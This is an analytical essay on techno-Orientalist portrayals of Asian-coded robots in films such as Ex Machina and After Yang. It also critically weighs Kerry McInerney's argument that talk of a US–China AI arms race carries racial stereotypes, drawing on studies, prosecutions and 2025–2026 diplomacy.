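The stereotype is easier to see in *Ex Machina*. Kyoko, played by the Japanese-born actress Sonoya Mizuno, serves the inventor Nathan food, provides him with sex and never speaks. Nathan's guest Caleb takes her for a human servant until she reveals that she is a machine. Cave and Dihal call this a second, hidden Turing test (a test of whether a machine can pass for human). Kyoko passes because neither Caleb nor the audience finds it strange that an Asian woman should be silent and obedient. McInerney and Drage discussed the same stereotype on The Good Robot with Anne Anlin Cheng, a literary scholar who studies how Western culture has treated Asian women as ornaments and objects.

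Cave and Dihal also describe a racial hierarchy of three androids, with the white Ava at the top, Kyoko below her, and the Black android Jasmine, whom the film shows without a head, at the bottom. This leaves out other androids, including white models that Nathan has discarded and an earlier one, played by a Mongolian actress, who speaks and demands her freedom. Nathan himself, a genius, is played by a Hispanic actor. The ranking is therefore less tidy than they suggest, though Kyoko's silence still fits it.

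A student essay in Confluence, a New York University journal, argues that the director, Alex Garland, uses Kyoko to comment on the stereotype. Caleb's mistake supports this, because the scene works only if viewers share his assumption and later recognise it. But a film can expose a stereotype and still give an Asian actress nothing else to play. Kyoko dies helping Ava to escape and, as Park observes, remains voiceless to the end.

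*After Yang* (2021) is about a family whose android, Yang, looks like a young Chinese man and helps care for their adopted daughter. Confluence's *After Yang* reads the film as subverting techno-Orientalism. Yang is literally an Asian machine, but the story is about his memories and attachments, and the family learns how little it knew about him only after he breaks down.

Some evidence also comes from online comments rather than interpretations of films. Megan Strait and colleagues, whose study Cave and Dihal describe, analysed comments on videos of three female androids, one Black, one white and one East Asian. The Black and Asian androids each received more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the white one. But each video showed a different robot, so something other than race may have affected the comments. The comments were also about robots, so they don't show that people think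 of Asian people as robotic.

McInerney finds the human version of the stereotype in talk of China as a "human factory". She thinks it is very important to criticize working conditions there, but she objects to treating mass production as an expression of Chinese culture, when it results from global capitalism and particular economic policies. People who talk this way also overlook China's artists and designers, and see its people as interchangeable workers who can make things but not invent them.

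## What is racial about the talk of a US–China AI arms race?

The "human factory" stereotype implies that people in China are interchangeable, which makes it easy to treat them all as agents of their government. McInerney finds this treatment in American talk of an "AI arms race" with China. She first wrote about it in *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI. The essay criticised "AI nationalism", the belief that a country's power in the world depends on leading in AI. She developed the argument in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), published in the journal *Big Data & Society*.

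Other critics had objected to the phrase "arms race" because AI is not a weapon in itself and private companies do most of the work on it. McInerney thought they had said too little about race.

### How she collected the rhetoric

Three researchers whom McInerney quotes found fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" from before 2016, and more than 50,000 by 2018. As a research fellow at AI Now, she followed the coverage for the institute's timeline of arms race rhetoric. During 2022 and 2023 she received daily Google alerts for eight search phrases, including "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition". She skimmed the headlines and entered the relevant articles, mostly from American media, in a database.

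She then used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of language for its underlying assumptions about power. As in her other feminist work, she was not trying to show that particular officials or journalists are prejudiced.

### A clash of civilisations

In a 1993 essay, the political theorist Samuel Huntington predicted that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilisations. He thought these would be harder to settle than political or economic conflicts, because people can change their policies but not what they are. His theory treats civilisations as fixed and separate. McInerney rejects it, but argues that Americans often describe the AI rivalry with China in its terms.

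One of her main sources is the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government body chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commissioners wrote that the United States "must win" the AI competition, which they also called a competition of values. Craig Smith, a journalist who worked with the commission, had gone further in 2019. He traced China's advantage in collecting data to Confucian philosophy, which he thought had taught people to respect hierarchy and accept government control with "docility". In 2023 Richard Moore, a US Air Force general, said America had a moral compass because it was a "Judeo-Christian society", and that "not everybody does".

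Smith's explanation is the best example of what McInerney objects to, because it presents a government's policy as a trait of its people. It is also a bad explanation, since Taiwan and South Korea share China's Confucian heritage but are democracies. The commission's report is a less clear example, because a competition of values could simply mean one between democratic and authoritarian government, which would put Taiwan and Japan on America's side.

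McInerney also finds echoes of racial science in biological metaphors, though she stretches the evidence. She quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares military automation to competing animals evolving in response to each other. But biologists borrowed the term "arms race" from the military, and Scharre is writing about the speed of machines. Her other example is a commentator's claim that the Soviet satellite Sputnik awoke "America's animal spirits". "Animal spirits" is a stock phrase in economics for confidence and drive.

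### From Japan to China

The Yellow Peril is the old Western fear of invasion or domination by people from East Asia. McInerney quotes a 1971 dictionary that defined it partly as a danger to Western civilisation from the growing power of "Oriental people", and partly as a threat to living standards from Asian labourers who would work for very little. In the 1980s American politicians and journalists wrote about Japanese cars and electronics in a similar way. McInerney uses the term "Yellow Techno-Peril" for talk about China's AI that combines this fear with techno-Orientalism, the picture of East Asia as advanced but inhuman.

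The comparison with Japan is her best argument that more than security is involved. Japan was a democracy and a military ally, so its success threatened American jobs and pride but not territory, yet it still caused a panic.

She has less evidence that the same stereotypes appear in coverage of AI. She writes that American reporters portray their Chinese competitors as untrustworthy, devious and brutal, but most of her evidence for this is historical. Her main quotation about AI is the commission's statement that China's "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". That statement is about a state's plans and could appear in a report on any powerful rival.

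### Treating people as part of the state

McInerney's most serious claim is that arms race talk makes Chinese people, including Chinese Americans, look like extensions of the Chinese state. Her historical example is Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman in Detroit. In 1982 two men from the car industry beat him to death, blaming him for the loss of American jobs to Japan. His death shows how people angry at a foreign industry can attack anyone who looks as if they might belong to it.

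Her modern example is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter Chinese economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because people with close ties to Chinese institutions are often of Chinese heritage, so prosecutors looking for Chinese spies would charge many of them even if they ignored race. Evidence of profiling would have to include how prosecutors treated people of other backgrounds who had done the same things. The magazine also found, more tellingly, that the initiative had grown from a campaign against espionage into a label for almost any case connected to China.

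McInerney also cites the Secure Campus Act, a bill that three Republican senators introduced in 2021. It would have barred Chinese nationals from getting visas for graduate study in science and technology. The bill failed, but it fits her claim well because it would have treated every Chinese student as a risk, whatever they had done. However, it was based on nationality and would not have applied to Chinese Americans.

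Neither example shows what talk of an AI arms race causes. Chin died decades before such talk began. The China Initiative started when the phrase was only beginning to spread, and it covered research and trade secrets of every kind. Still, as precedents, they make it reasonable to worry about the effects of such talk.

### Would a count find the same thing?

*Yellow Techno-Peril* has no coding scheme. McInerney does not report how many articles she collected or how many used civilisational language, so a reader can't tell whether Smith and Moore are typical. Her search phrases also favoured stories about competition. Nearly all the statements she quotes to show a clash of civilisations date from 2017 to 2021, before she set up the alerts, though Moore's is the main exception. Many of the speakers are officials or former officials, so the quotations are better evidence about Washington than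 about the American press.

For *Sociotechnical imaginaries and digital orientalism in social media discourses*, Nguyen (2025) collected about two million English-language tweets from 2010 to 2021 that contained the word "tech" and the name of China, India, Japan or South Korea. Software grouped the tweets by topic. Nguyen then labelled the 230 largest relevant groups, which held about a quarter of all the tweets, and merged them into 28 themes.

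Cyberattacks and geopolitical conflict made up over 18% of the tweets about China in an average year, compared with about 3% for India. The share passed 30% in 2019 and 2020, when the United States was acting against the Chinese company Huawei. But three business themes (industry, large technology companies, and trends and innovation) together made up about 42%. Anyone who searches mainly for stories about competition will miss most of these business tweets.

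Nguyen counted topics rather than expressions of prejudice. The conflict theme includes a headline reporting that China rejected accusations of hacking, and it would also include a tweet about a real cyberattack. Some of the most openly racist tweets Nguyen quotes are about Indian call centres and complain about accents and lost jobs.

The tweets about Japan and South Korea are harder for McInerney to explain. Both countries are East Asian and technologically advanced, yet Nguyen found that people mostly wrote about them with approval and did not present them as threats to the West. Nguyen attributes the difference to their alliance with the United States. The nuclear arms race is a similar problem for McInerney, because Americans also used zero-sum language about the Soviet Union, most of whose leaders were white.

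So hostility seems to depend mainly on whether Americans feel threatened, either by an army or, as with Japan in the 1980s, by an industry. Race may still affect what form the hostility takes and who suffers from it. This is a weaker claim than McInerney's, but it fits both the panic about Japan and Americans' later approval of it.

### China's own rhetoric, and real threats

McInerney deliberately leaves out how people in China talk about AI. That is a reasonable limit for one article, but it makes her account one-sided. According to E-International Relations' *AI Nationalism and the Multipolar Future*, both governments use nationalist and civilisational narratives to justify their control of data, infrastructure and algorithms. An American who describes China as a distinct civilisation may therefore be repeating something that Chinese officials like to say themselves. Suspicion also exists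 on both sides. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

Some American worries about China are well founded. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that American controls on technology could push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. A war there would be a disaster regardless of how people had talked about it beforehand. McInerney does not deny such dangers. She calls criticism of the Chinese government's authoritarianism and violence legitimate, citing its persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and her earlier essay describes concerns about surveillance as "urgent and necessary".

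McInerney asks writers to distinguish a government from its people. Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak give a practical reason for this in *China in Global Tech Discourse*. Commentators who treat China as a single bloc overlook the people there who resist abuses, such as delivery workers who speak out about their conditions. Whittaker and colleagues want both Chinese and American institutions held to account, and think that arguing over which country is worse distracts from this.

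### Does the talk make AI less safe?

McInerney recommends that journalists and policymakers ask whether "arms race" is an accurate or useful term, avoid presenting the US and China as irreconcilable civilisations, and take care not to treat Chinese people as representatives of their government. She also wants more research on race in the international politics of AI.

Part of her reason is safety. If each side believes the winner takes everything, each has a motive to skip tests and precautions that would slow it down. McInerney takes this argument from Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who published it in 2018. She adds a warning from Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who point out that the United States built more nuclear weapons than it needed because it wrongly believed first the Nazis and then the Soviets were ahead.

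Companies can also use the race to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before the US Senate to answer for a scandal over users' data. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that he told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies.

These are good reasons to distrust arms race talk, but none of them depends on race. A contest with Germany would give companies the same excuse and engineers the same motive to hurry. McInerney adds a possible explanation of why the warning about China persuades people so easily. To test it, researchers could give some people a story about Chinese AI and others the same story about a European rival, then ask how much regulation each group would give up.

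### The rhetoric since 2024

Talk of a US–China AI arms race has grown more common since McInerney's article. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed many Americans in the industry. The next month Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, told analysts that "we are at war with China" (Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*).

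By 2026 the phrase "AI arms race" had become routine. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, quotes a memo that the US defence secretary signed that January, in which the words "in the AI arms race" introduce a sentence about how quickly the military should be able to replace parts of its computer systems. Singh objects that the memo takes the race for granted. But nothing in the sentence concerns Chinese people or culture, and the use of such a common phrase is poor evidence of racial thinking on its own.

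How people treat their colleagues provides better evidence. In autumn 2026, news reports alleged that a Chinese businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, might be a spy. The Justice Department has not found sufficient evidence that she was. Tang (2026), in *Asian American women feel the impact of Nvidia CEO affair scandal*, reported that other Asian American women in technology then faced jokes about being spies and questions about laptop security when they visited China. The questions could reflect ordinary company policy, but the jokes are close to what McInerney describes. The accounts came second-hand, from a board member of a civil rights group, and an allegation of spying, rather than talk of an arms race, prompted the jokes and questions.

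In *Is investigation into Jensen Huang about counter-espionage* (2026), the Chinese state media outlet Global Times said American media had spun the story "with more imagination than evidence", and asked in the headline whether the investigation was a "political witch hunt". A government can use a fair complaint about prejudice to deflect questions about its own conduct, which is another reason to study the rhetoric of both countries.

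### Has it prevented cooperation?

In the abstract of *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney writes that civilisational rhetoric makes the US and China seem opposed by nature, "thus foreclosing the possibility" of more cooperative alternatives. Events in September 2026 count against this claim if it is taken literally. After a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that President Trump had said the main thing in the AI race was beating China.

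The Nvidia affair did not stop the talks either. The Star's *Will Nvidia former CEO Jensen Huang's affair become another 'spy balloon' saga* (2026) reports that one analyst warned of a diplomatic freeze like the one in 2023, when a Chinese balloon flew over the United States. Days later Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the allegations had not come up and that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips that week.

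McInerney could still be right that the rhetoric makes cooperation harder. The September summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts valued the new working groups. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the new AI safety channel. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a hotline of the kind that enemies need more than friends do. Fear of China's AI may even have helped to produce the agreement.

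Trump's public statements were also more hostile than his diplomacy. Two days before the summit, he told the United Nations that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while Bessent was proposing the incident channel in private. Roytburg (2026) describes this gap in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. If leaders can talk about a race in public while negotiating in private, such talk constrains them less than McInerney suggests. It may do more harm to people who have no part in the negotiations, such as the women in Tang's report.

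### Can her critique fit with Global AI Narratives?

McInerney and the Centre's Global AI Narratives project both object that a few Western stories dominate the debate. But the project began by asking how cultures differ, while McInerney advises writers to explain Chinese AI policy by political and economic incentives and racial ideologies rather than by inherent cultural difference. The project's book arranges AI stories by region, and a careless reader could use it to make arguments like Smith's.

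The two can fit together if researchers describe a country's stories without assuming that they explain what its government does. In her earlier essay, McInerney accepts that "real cultural and political differences matter". In both the essay and the article, she cites Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who studied barriers to cross-cultural cooperation on AI ethics. They think that values do differ between cultures, but that claims about the differences often rest on unexamined assumptions and lack evidence. If they are right, the answer to Smith is better evidence of what people in China think and write, and workshops with scholars and writers from each region are one way to get it.

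McInerney also cites a 2023 work by Cave and Dihal, who edited the project's book. They trace America's reverence for technology to the "ideological needs of settler colonialism", meaning that settlers needed to justify taking other people's land. Cave and Dihal are describing a national culture, but they don't present it as permanent, because they explain how it arose and whose interests it served.

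McInerney's own argument has to meet the same standard. She rejects the idea that a philosophy from the fifth century BC explains Chinese policy today, yet she explains American rhetoric by a fear she traces back to Genghis Khan. Her explanation is better than Smith's where she can show how the fear passed from one period to the next, through laws, popular fiction and the panic about Japan, but it has a similar weakness where she has only a resemblance between old and new language.

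McInerney's advice still conflicts with the Templeton World Charity Foundation's claim that public perceptions will largely decide each region's approach to AI, because that claim explains policy by culture and her advice is to reject such explanations unless there is evidence for them. Flattering comparisons are also risky. The contrast between Japan's friendly robots and the Western killer robot is close to what Nguyen calls "soft" digital orientalism, an admiring picture of high-tech Japan that some Twitter users who had been there disputed. The project's researchers can reduce this risk by showing how much stories vary within a single country, as the book's chapter on the evil and funny robots of Soviet science fiction does.
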